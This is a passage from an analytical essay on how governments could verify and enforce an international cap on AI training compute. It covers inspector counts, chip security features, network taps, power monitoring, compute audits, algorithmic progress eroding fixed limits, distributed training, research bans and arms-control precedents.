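Shavit estimates that about 232,000 chips would need to be checked each year. He thinks one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, particularly if owners sent them to a central site, so 232 inspectors would be enough. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. The table applies the same assumptions to other limits.

| Size of the forbidden run | Chips needed for 30 days | Checks a year | Inspectors |
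|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 129 | 2.3 million | 2,300 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,290 | 230,000 | 230 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12,900 | 23,000 | 23 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 129,000 | 2,300 | 2 or 3 |

He imagines a stock of chips equal to about 30 million H100s, somewhat more than the world has now. He also assumes that the cheat runs every chip at full speed. At a more realistic 30% of full speed, a run would need over three times as many chips, so inspectors would need less than a third as many checks.

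The guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the threshold, because weights recorded before a run passes the threshold aren't evidence of a violation. Inspectors also might not catch a run until as long as 30 days after it ends, when the owner could already have copied the finished model to other machines. They could catch it sooner by setting a lower threshold and checking chips continuously, but that takes more checks.

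The formula also assumes that an inspector who checks a misused chip will detect the misuse. If the owner can stop the recording without leaving a trace, extra checks do not help.

### Security features in and around the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chip, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, and that a cheater would have trouble defeating all six.

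The layers are not fully independent. Baker and colleagues expect both taps and sensors to need trusted clusters to analyse their data confidentially. A government that secretly controlled those clusters could defeat both layers at once.

Security features built into the chip could reveal the most about what it is doing. "Secure boot" makes a chip start only with approved software. "Confidential computing" encrypts data while the chip processes it and lets the chip certify to an outsider which software it is running. Nvidia's H100 and its successors already offer confidential computing because cloud customers want it too.

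These features are better at protecting customers from outsiders than they would be at stopping a chip's owner from cheating on a treaty. An owner with unlimited time alone with a chip can probably defeat its security. A chip's designer or manufacturer may also have built in a secret way around that security, so China would have to trust American designers and the United States would have to trust Huawei. Inspectors could scan a sample of chips and compare them with a published design, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. Older chips might also need to be replaced.

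One alternative is FlexHEG, a processor that sits beside the AI chips in a tamper-proof case and keeps its own record of what they do. It could count the FLOP in a training run, record hashes of the data and help prove that certain operations did not happen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates FlexHEG, too, as needing research and development.

The same review covers chips that would refuse to start a large training run until several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen if one party doesn't answer. Such a lock would enforce a cap directly, but it would let whoever controlled the keys shut down another country's AI. For this reason, Baker and colleagues want any enforcement action to require approval from more than one party.

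### Network taps and re-computation

Other researchers would monitor a cluster's data cables instead of its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world to compute hashes of everything that passes. An auditor could later pick some of the traffic and demand the original data. The owner would send the data to a secure facility, which would check it against the hashes and the declared work.

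Suppose a data centre claims that it only answers customers' questions. The facility can give the declared model a recorded question and check whether its answer matches the recorded one. It can also estimate how much computing all the declared questions needed. If the chips could have done twice as much, the owner has to explain what the chips did the rest of the time.

Taps at the boundary are cheap because little data enters or leaves. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that they would add less than 0.01% to the cost of a data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion one. But boundary taps do not show what the chips do between receiving a question and sending an answer. Taps between the chips would show more of that, but they would have to handle far more data and would be harder to introduce.

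Re-computation needs machines that both sides trust, and the United States and China may not be able to agree on any. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper (Cankaya 2026), proposes that each side bring its own computers. Both sets re-run the same work and the system compares the results, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. If one side rigged its machines to approve a false declaration, the other side's results should differ. The two sides would still have to keep the data from leaking and agree on what to do when results differ because of a fault rather than cheating.

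This is a sensible way around the problem of suspect chips, but so far it is only a design. It also covers only declared computers, since the fingerprinting paper explicitly excludes hidden ones.

Cryptography may eventually make some of the re-computation unnecessary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a system that produces a mathematical proof that a response came from a particular model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. An inspector could use them to check an answer without seeing the model, but could not tell from them whether the data centre had also done undeclared work.

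Training is harder to prove. In a paper on cryptographic proofs of training, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical method of verifying training exists, so governments still have to rely on developers' own reports of training compute.

### Measuring power

A chip's use of electricity changes with its work, and an inspector can measure it without the owner's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has the most encouraging test so far. He used a Rogowski coil, a loop that goes round a cable and senses the current in it, to record 23.4 hours of a GPU's current while it trained models, ran them or stood idle. (A GPU is the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.)

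Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to only the permitted work, inference and idling, and had it flag anything that looked different. Inspectors using this method would not need examples of every way to cheat. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including training he disguised in five ways. When he alternated between forbidden training and declared inference, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within 3 seconds.

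It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 100,000 chips separately would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could probably ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands at once. But the experiment measured current at the GPU level, so it is unknown how well this works across a whole cluster.

The more serious weakness is the initial recording of permitted work. If an owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and miss it later. Inspectors would therefore need to control the recording, perhaps by running the declared work themselves. If the recording instead leaves out something legitimate, the false alarms make the mistake obvious. When Kimpson omitted idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle.

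A meter is easier to install where electricity enters the building. A large training run keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a site's power draw can also fall to 20–25% of its maximum within seconds when many chips pause, and recover just as fast. Demand for inference varies more randomly.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether a meter on a whole site could detect training from these patterns, and considers other kinds of work that can look like training. It uses synthetic power readings because the researchers had no real ones. It will remain much weaker evidence than Kimpson's until somebody repeats the test on a working data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

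### Inspectors, staff and spies

Most of the technical methods need on-site inspectors to check the seals on sensors, count the chips and make sure no cable bypasses a tap. Inspections are less useful for learning what a chip is computing.

Staff may know things that a power meter could not reveal. An engineer, for example, can say that a job labelled "customer service" was really producing training data. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, and interviews nearly as simple, but do not know how well either would work. That depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Better lie detectors might help, although governments could easily abuse them. Intelligence agencies can act without the other country's consent, but they may be unable to show a neutral party how they know something.

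The methods that are ready are therefore the ones whose effectiveness is hardest to predict. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The field is growing but still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May meeting on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

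### Allowing inference but not training

A simpler treaty might ban large-scale training and let data centres run only approved models. Inspectors would need to confirm only that each output came from an approved model and that the chips had little capacity left for anything else. They would not have to examine training history.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training from inference. A model in training may produce millions of attempts at a task, which the developer scores and uses to adjust the weights. Producing those attempts is inference, and a developer could try to pass it off as work for customers.

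*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests several ways to make it difficult to secretly train AI on chips declared for inference. Inspectors could give the chips checkable filler work, or fill their memory with data that inspectors can ask for at any time, so that over 95% of the computing is accounted for. They could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, before a developer had time to load newly trained weights. They could re-compute outputs to limit how much information an owner can hide in them. The article estimates that the more aggressive measures could probably delay progress by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. It says developers could probably work around weaker measures, because existing prototypes for verifying inference leave too much slack.

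In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 5% of the computing power is equal to 5,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about eight days at 30% of peak speed. Accounting for 95% of the computing would therefore not be enough to enforce MIRI's limit without the other measures.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, supports work on these methods but warns against relying on them alone. Verifying training is technically harder, but it would let some training continue. A government that wants new medical models may refuse a treaty that stops all training, even if it is easy to verify.

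### Auditing how companies divide their compute

The proposals to limit the share of compute spent on research rely on a different kind of check, similar to a financial audit. Lifland calls it "verified compute allocation disclosures". In Larsen and Dean's version, the company logs who started each job, how many chip-hours it used, and the code and data or the model involved. If an AI agent started the job, the company records which one.

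The company then uses AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs. In an example disclosure, 64% of the compute goes to research on more capable models, 19% to serving customers, 4% to screening for misuse, and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but produces text that the company later trains on, so it counts as research on more capable models, which raises that category to 66%. The company would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other research" category.

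Lifland divides the auditor's work into two parts: confirming that the visible computing matches the report, and making sure that no computing is hidden. A company could evade the first check by mislabelling research and the second by renting chips elsewhere. Privacy makes the first check harder, because some customers have contracts under which the company keeps no record of their conversations. For those customers, an auditor would see how much text was processed but not what it was about.

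Larsen and Dean do not think the basic method could withstand the pressure to cheat once a limit slowed companies down. They argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even then, though this figure is an estimate rather than a measured result. They published the proposal quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. If the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might really be using 26%. If research speeds up with the square root of compute, its progress would be about 14% faster than at 20% (√(26 ÷ 20) ≈ 1.14). A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research could still work with that error. But 6% is far too much for a ban on large training runs, because 6% of the compute OpenAI used in 2025 is about 100,000 H100-equivalents,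 enough to repeat the training of GPT-4 in about eight days.

Companies have begun to disclose some of what their chips are doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own figures on how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its internal risk teams. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third estimated to have gone on serving customers.

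Securities filings are useful because companies take a legal risk by misstating them, and Larsen and Dean want compute disclosures to carry similar liability. But dollar figures are a rough guide to chip-hours, and the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter a government from ordering a company to falsify its records.

### Telling a weapons simulation from other work

Most of these tools compare a chip's behaviour with what its owner has declared. They are less suited to identifying an unknown program, which an inspector would need to do to enforce a ban on weapons simulation.

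Inspectors should be able to tell AI training from weapons simulation fairly easily if they can see which operations a chip performs, because simulations mostly use more precise arithmetic. It is harder without that information. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing other scientific work, such as climate modelling. Kimpson's monitor would probably flag a simulation as unlike the declared inference, but the alarm would not show what kind of program caused it.

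Until somebody solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from recording and press owners to reduce that number over time. That could be a large loophole, since exempting 5% of today's chips would leave about a million H100-equivalents unrecorded.

Distinguishing a weapons simulation from a climate model is even harder. Both calculate how fluids move and how radiation carries heat, using high-precision arithmetic. Their power readings may look much the same. The clearest differences are in the code and the data, such as equations for how plutonium behaves under pressure.

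A climate scientist could show that a program was what they had declared by letting inspectors re-run a sample of the work on a trusted cluster. A weapons laboratory could not do this without exposing its codes to the other side's inspectors. Inspectors could therefore clear civilian computers one by one, but a laboratory doing secret work would have to stay outside the system or shut down its machines.

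Inspectors might also be monitoring the wrong sites. A useful weapons simulation can run on a handful of modern chips, fewer than even MIRI's draft would cover, so taps and meters in large data centres would do little to enforce a ban like the one in Section T of the Iran deal.

### Switching the chips off

If governments agreed to stop frontier training tomorrow, they would probably have to turn data centres off. David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes this in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, and expects such a treaty to rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would then allow the data centres to restart. He writes as a non-expert, but his view fits the evidence. Lifland treats shutting off the GPUs as the extreme option, which would not require detailed reports of how companies use their compute.

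Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what it is computing. Inspectors could disconnect the power, seal the switches and leave a meter on the supply. Suppose someone secretly runs 1,000 chips in a building that holds 100,000. If the data centre is operating normally, these chips add about 1% to its electricity use, which normal fluctuations could hide. If everything else is off, they draw about a megawatt in a building that should need only enough power for lights and security. They also give off heat that a satellite or a visiting inspector might notice. Inspectors don't need to see code, data or models, so the owner's secrets are fairly safe.

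The owner could still remove chips and use them elsewhere. Inspectors would need cameras at the doors, regular counts of the hardware, and electronic challenges to randomly chosen chips so that nobody could substitute dummies. They would also have to search for undeclared sites, as under any other cap.

Shutting down data centres is expensive because they also serve customers. Governments could reduce the cost by closing some sites and leaving others open for inference, but then they would need to verify the work at the open sites. The owner of a sealed data centre can also expel the inspectors and restart it, and a large one could finish a forbidden run within days. Storing the chips or essential power equipment elsewhere, under joint guard, would give the other parties more warning.

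## How a fixed limit loses its force

A compute cap would weaken over time even with perfect inspection, because developers keep learning to get more out of each operation. The parties to an AI cap would therefore have to keep lowering it, whereas American officials in the 1990s kept raising their limits on supercomputer exports as computers got faster.

A fixed limit loses its force mainly because methods improve, but also because chips get cheaper, so more people can afford a forbidden training run. Developers can also spread a run over many small sites, or improve a model after its main training.

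### How quickly training needs less compute

Suppose a model took 10^25 FLOP to train last year and somebody matches its performance this year with 10^24. Researchers would call that tenfold reduction "software progress", a term that covers better data as well as better algorithms.

The most commonly quoted rate, threefold a year, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Scher and colleagues rely on that rate in their draft treaty. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, including a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

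Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured how fast the training compute needed to reach each of a series of capability levels had fallen. The weighted average was 60-fold a year and the median was 16-fold. It predicts about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. In the paper's discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought 60 was too high but 3 was too low.

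The estimates vary so much because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and developers can tune models to do well on them. Ho reports that fitting a trend line to a handful of models can give absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. He also accepts that the growth rate in one of his own papers may have been up to nine times too high. The evidence supports a rate of several-fold a year reasonably well, but not any particular number.

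A cap might itself slow this progress, because some innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP and three-quarters of it at 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 to two such innovations: the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern is general, much of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms came from spending more on compute, and that progress would fade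 if a treaty stopped runs from growing.

That would favor a cap, but the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10^23. Ho also points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and he attributes this more to better data. A limit on the size of runs would not stop developers from improving their data. They can even get better data from existing models by distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

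The highest estimates of how fast compute requirements are falling describe how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached, sometimes by distilling an existing model. No superintelligence exists to distil, so these estimates probably exaggerate how fast the compute needed to build the first one is falling.

### Prices, chips and prediction error

Several other trends that come up in the same arguments are easy to confuse with software progress. One is the price of getting a given benchmark score from a finished model, which *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question, and under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents. The price falls about 75-fold a year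 just after a model first reaches a score, but slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

*The Price of Progress* (Thompson and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running AI models at a given level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Part of that fall came from competition and cheaper chips, so it can't be converted directly into a reduction in training FLOP. When the researchers looked only at open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and adjusted for cheaper hardware, they attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. For a cap on computing power, falling prices matter most if a dangerous model already exists, because more people can then afford to run it.

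Chips improve much more slowly than software. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar has bought 49% more AI computing power each year since 2023. This does not make a run of 10^24 FLOP any more capable, but it does affect who can pay for one. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the trend continues, the same computing power will cost far less in 2030:

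$500,000 ÷ 1.49^5 ≈ $68,000

Many small companies could then afford to exceed the limit, and inspectors would have to monitor them all.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any fine-tuning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

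Larger runs and better methods both reduce this loss, so the data do not show how much compute OpenAI saved. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied all its accumulated research at once. If so, the recent pace is a burst and may not last. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) also reports METR's observation that the acceleration does not show up in two broad indices of model capability. "Seven times faster" is therefore not a measure of how quickly a FLOP limit loses its force.

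### From 100,000 chips to 100

Suppose that a forbidden model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today, and that the developer always allows the same time for the run. If the compute needed falls *r*-fold a year, the developer will need only *N* chips after this many years:

ln(100,000 ÷ N) ÷ ln(r)

The table gives the result for the older estimate, for Ho's new best guess and for the top of his range.

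| Chips needed | At 3-fold a year | At 10-fold a year | At 50-fold a year | What it means for detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months | near the limit of what satellites reliably reveal |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 14 months | cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 21 months | ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 8 years | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | no duty to register under MIRI's draft |

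Once 10,000 chips are enough to train the model, inspectors can no longer rely on satellites and must rely more on chip records and informants. At 1,000 chips, the records also begin to fail, because that is one in 20,000 of the world's chips and no count is likely to be that accurate. At 100, many companies and universities could break the rule, so a treaty would depend on each government closely policing its own country. At 16, a developer could train the model on a cluster that the treaty does not require anyone to declare.

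The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. At tenfold a year, if governments took three years to negotiate a treaty, 100 chips would be enough by the time it took effect. But the calculation assumes that progress continues at the same pace under the cap, which is doubtful if large runs drive much of it. It also ignores that cheating is easier because newer chips use less power for the same work, and because a developer who can wait four times as long needs only a quarter as many chips.

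### Training spread over many sites

Under MIRI's original draft, chips count towards the same 16-chip limit if they share a building or a job, or if they are linked at more than 25 gigabits a second. The drafters chose that speed because it is slower than the connections AI developers normally use but faster than almost any home internet connection. They assumed that training a large model over slower links was impractical.

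MIRI concedes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that this left a gap. The draft also forbade joint training over slower connections, but if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger operation.

In April 2026 MIRI therefore added a second threshold. Owners would have to register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, even if it was below the limit on computing power. The figure is the combined memory of 16 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each. Chips differ in how much memory they have for their speed. An owner whose chips were as fast as an H100 but had twice the memory would reach the new threshold at 8 chips instead of 16.

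MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. The extra sites probably matter more than the cost, because a government that wanted the model badly enough would pay the extra. The operation would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and MIRI thinks it would be impossible to guarantee that none of them talked.

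Even if these figures are right, the benefit will not last. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, better methods cancel a doubling of cost in less than eight months and a fivefold increase in sites in about a year and a half.

In *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) considers lowering the cluster limit again, which would bring more small owners under inspection. Governments could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise it. For declared sites, Scher and Thiergart favour restricting external connections. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but an external link just fast enough to carry the text of questions and answers, and far too slow for training. Inspectors would need to visit the site but would not need to see the owner's code.

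### Gains after the main training run

A developer can also improve a model without a bigger pretraining run. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

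The best models gained 6 points per year on Epoch AI's capabilities index until reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and 14 points per year afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three of four measures. The paper cannot fully separate the causes because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more inference at about the same time.

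A limit on total training FLOP covers reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning if inspectors count them properly, but it does not cover inference. This is a serious omission because extra inference can replace some training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says that, for tasks a model can do at all, letting the model compute for longer is often more efficient than giving it more reinforcement learning.

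Barnett argues that if a model needs a great deal of inference to be dangerous, only large clusters can provide it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. This protection would weaken as inference came to require less computing power.

### Capping loss or inference instead

One response is to limit something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use pretraining loss as a common measure for safety standards. A limit on loss would catch a model that a better algorithm had made more capable, even if the training run was small, because loss measures the result of pretraining rather than the compute used.

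A cap on pretraining loss would miss improvements made after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal pretraining loss, later ones scored higher on Epoch AI's index, by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models as a whole gained 13.3 points a year. A cap on loss would therefore at most halve the pace of progress if the same relationship held for the leading companies' models, and Ivanov is not sure that it would.

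Inspectors would also find loss harder to compare than FLOP. Mowshowitz notes that loss depends on how each developer divides text into units and on the data it uses. A developer might also raise its model's loss on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but could be arbitrarily capable.

Governments could also cap or monitor inference, but this would be much more intrusive because a finished model needs so few chips to run. Barnett adds that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, so a state might be unable to prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights inside secure, closely monitored data centres, but this works only for models that have never leaked. For these reasons, the MIRI proposals concentrate on training.

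### Lowering the cap on a schedule

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, holding capability constant would require the parties to lower MIRI's ban from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22, its present threshold for monitoring, in a little over four years. They would also have to lower the cluster limit from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, they would have to lower the ban by the same amount in two years and the cluster limit in just over one.

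MIRI's limits start with some margin, so the parties might be able to wait before tightening them, but nobody knows how long. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

The parties could avoid renegotiating the cap each year by agreeing in advance on a schedule for lowering it. But they would have to choose a rate, and Ho's range implies anything from an 8-fold to a 125,000-fold cut over three years. If the rate were too slow, the cap would permit what it was meant to prevent, and if it were too fast, the cap would outlaw a lot of harmless work and give members a reason to leave.

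### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would rather slow the progress itself. Their agreement would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and research that undermines verification, such as better methods of distributed training. They give three reasons. Steady progress erodes the thresholds. A sudden advance could erode them without warning; the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than today's neural networks might also need far less compute from the start.

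Barnett reaches the same conclusion about any restraint that has to last more than a few months. He classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, unlike a failure of chip monitoring, which governments can repair.

Scher and colleagues think verification is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would treat an unfamiliar technique in a permitted training run as evidence of forbidden research. Barnett adds that a government would have trouble recruiting leading researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

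He also sees several ways this could fail. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A government might refuse to open its classified programmes, and then it could not prove that it had no secret AI project, even if it had none. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, watching the human researchers would achieve much less.

Limiting the compute available for experiments is a less intrusive option, and the research-share proposals of Lifland and of Larsen and Dean do this. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress depends on both labour and experimental compute:

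progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Under this formula, a company that halves its research compute and keeps the same staff still progresses at 73% of its former pace (0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73). With a tenth of the compute, it progresses at 35%. A compute limit would therefore slow research a good deal without anybody policing ideas, but a fixed cap would still become less effective over time. The limit would also do little to slow discoveries that need only small experiments.

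### Scientific freedom and surveillance

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They defend it as a practical necessity because AI improves through both computing power and algorithms, and could keep improving through one if only the other were limited. They point to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

They also accept that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor training, but argue that the present course is worse because superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They add that governments already conduct surveillance and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers, international control and transparency could limit abuse.

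The comparison with superintelligence will persuade only people who think superintelligence is a real prospect. For others, the better argument for a research ban is that it would require monitoring fewer people. If research continues, the cap can stay effective only by covering ever smaller computers, and so ever more people. A research ban would mostly affect a few tens of thousands of specialists, although they would lose the freedom to do work that is legal and often useful today.

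It is also uncertain how narrow the ban could be. Scher and colleagues hope to spare other sciences but say the ban might have to be "somewhat broad within AI", and they would extend it to new approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A technique that trains a weather model with half the compute may work equally well on a language model, and an official would have to decide whether the inventor could publish the technique.

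## Inspection rights and responses to a breach

A government may turn inspectors away even if their methods work and it has nothing to hide. If inspectors find a breach, other governments have to stop the forbidden training run before it finishes. Older arms control agreements faced both problems, but governments usually had much more time to respond than they would under an AI treaty.

### Three inspections or seven

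In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They had reduced their request from about 20 visits a year to seven, but Nikita Khrushchev offered only three. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal.

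Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number, three visits or seven, came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and no calculation could show whether either was enough. Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test. If inspectors chose at random, three visits would give them a 3% chance of finding it, and seven visits a 7% chance. If ten of the tremors were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be about 27% and 53%.

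Negotiators of a compute cap would have to agree on how many inspections to allow, who chooses the sites, and how much notice the owner gets. Arms control treaties have given inspectors more access over time, often with conditions. Under the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, an on-site inspection would need 30 votes on a council of 51 states. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but no member had done so by 2025.

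A state that refuses inspections may later accept them. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev let American inspectors visit Soviet missile bases, though earlier Soviet leaders had resisted such inspections for decades. Changes of leadership and social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

### What an inspection gives away

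Rivals seldom agree to arm less, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute this to monitoring, which has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state.

The argument can be written as an inequality. Let *a* be the least access that would satisfy the inspecting side, and *b* the most that the inspected side can safely give. An agreement is possible only if:

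a ≤ b

Iraq in the 1990s is an example of how inspections can go wrong. It obstructed the most intrusive UN inspections even after it had destroyed most of its forbidden weapons. American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings.

An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also sees the cooling plant, substation and network connections, which an attacker would want to damage. If inspectors examine the workload, they may learn how the owner trains its models or which machines serve the armed forces. Privacy-preserving checks would protect the code and weights, but inspectors on site would still see the physical infrastructure.

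A stricter cap makes the inequality harder to satisfy. Under a loose cap, inspectors could visit only large sites, but under MIRI's cap they might need access to any building that could hold 17 chips, including military bases and the offices of intelligence agencies. A government could accept visits to its largest data centres and still refuse access to these buildings.

Civilian uses also make agreement harder, because states want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian benefits. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine this dilemma by asking how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is built into both the economy and the armed forces. For AI data centres, the two uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is deeply built into both sectors. Inspectors have to look closely to tell forbidden training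 from ordinary business, which may expose both company and government secrets.

### The time available

Other governments can stop a breach only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect < breakout time

American negotiators designed the Iran deal's enrichment limits to keep Iran about a year away from having enough uranium for one bomb. A state that already had AI chips could be much closer to finishing a forbidden run. The table assumes that chips work together without loss at 30% of their peak speed.

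| What the state has when it breaks out | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million H100-equivalents, as many as OpenAI used in 2025 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 9 hours | 39 days | 13 months |
| No chips and no factories to make them | a decade or more | a decade or more | a decade or more |

MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP includes a safety margin, so a state that passed it in half an hour would probably not have a dangerous model yet. But even a run of 10^27 FLOP could finish in less than 24 days, which is how long inspectors might have waited to enter an undeclared site under the Iran deal.

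The estimate of a decade or more comes from Scher and colleagues, who assume that governments have dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain. Destroying only the chips would achieve far less, because a state that controlled the factories could replace 100,000 H100-equivalents in under five days at the rate Broadcom was shipping chips in the third quarter of 2026. Closing the factories would be extremely expensive, because the most advanced plants also make processors for phones and laptops. Governments could close only the packaging and memory lines that AI chips need, but a state could presumably reopen those much sooner.

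Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and monitor them, so that people can go on using existing AI models. They are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough. Keeping the chips means that a response to a breach has to work within days or weeks.

### Breaches without a penalty

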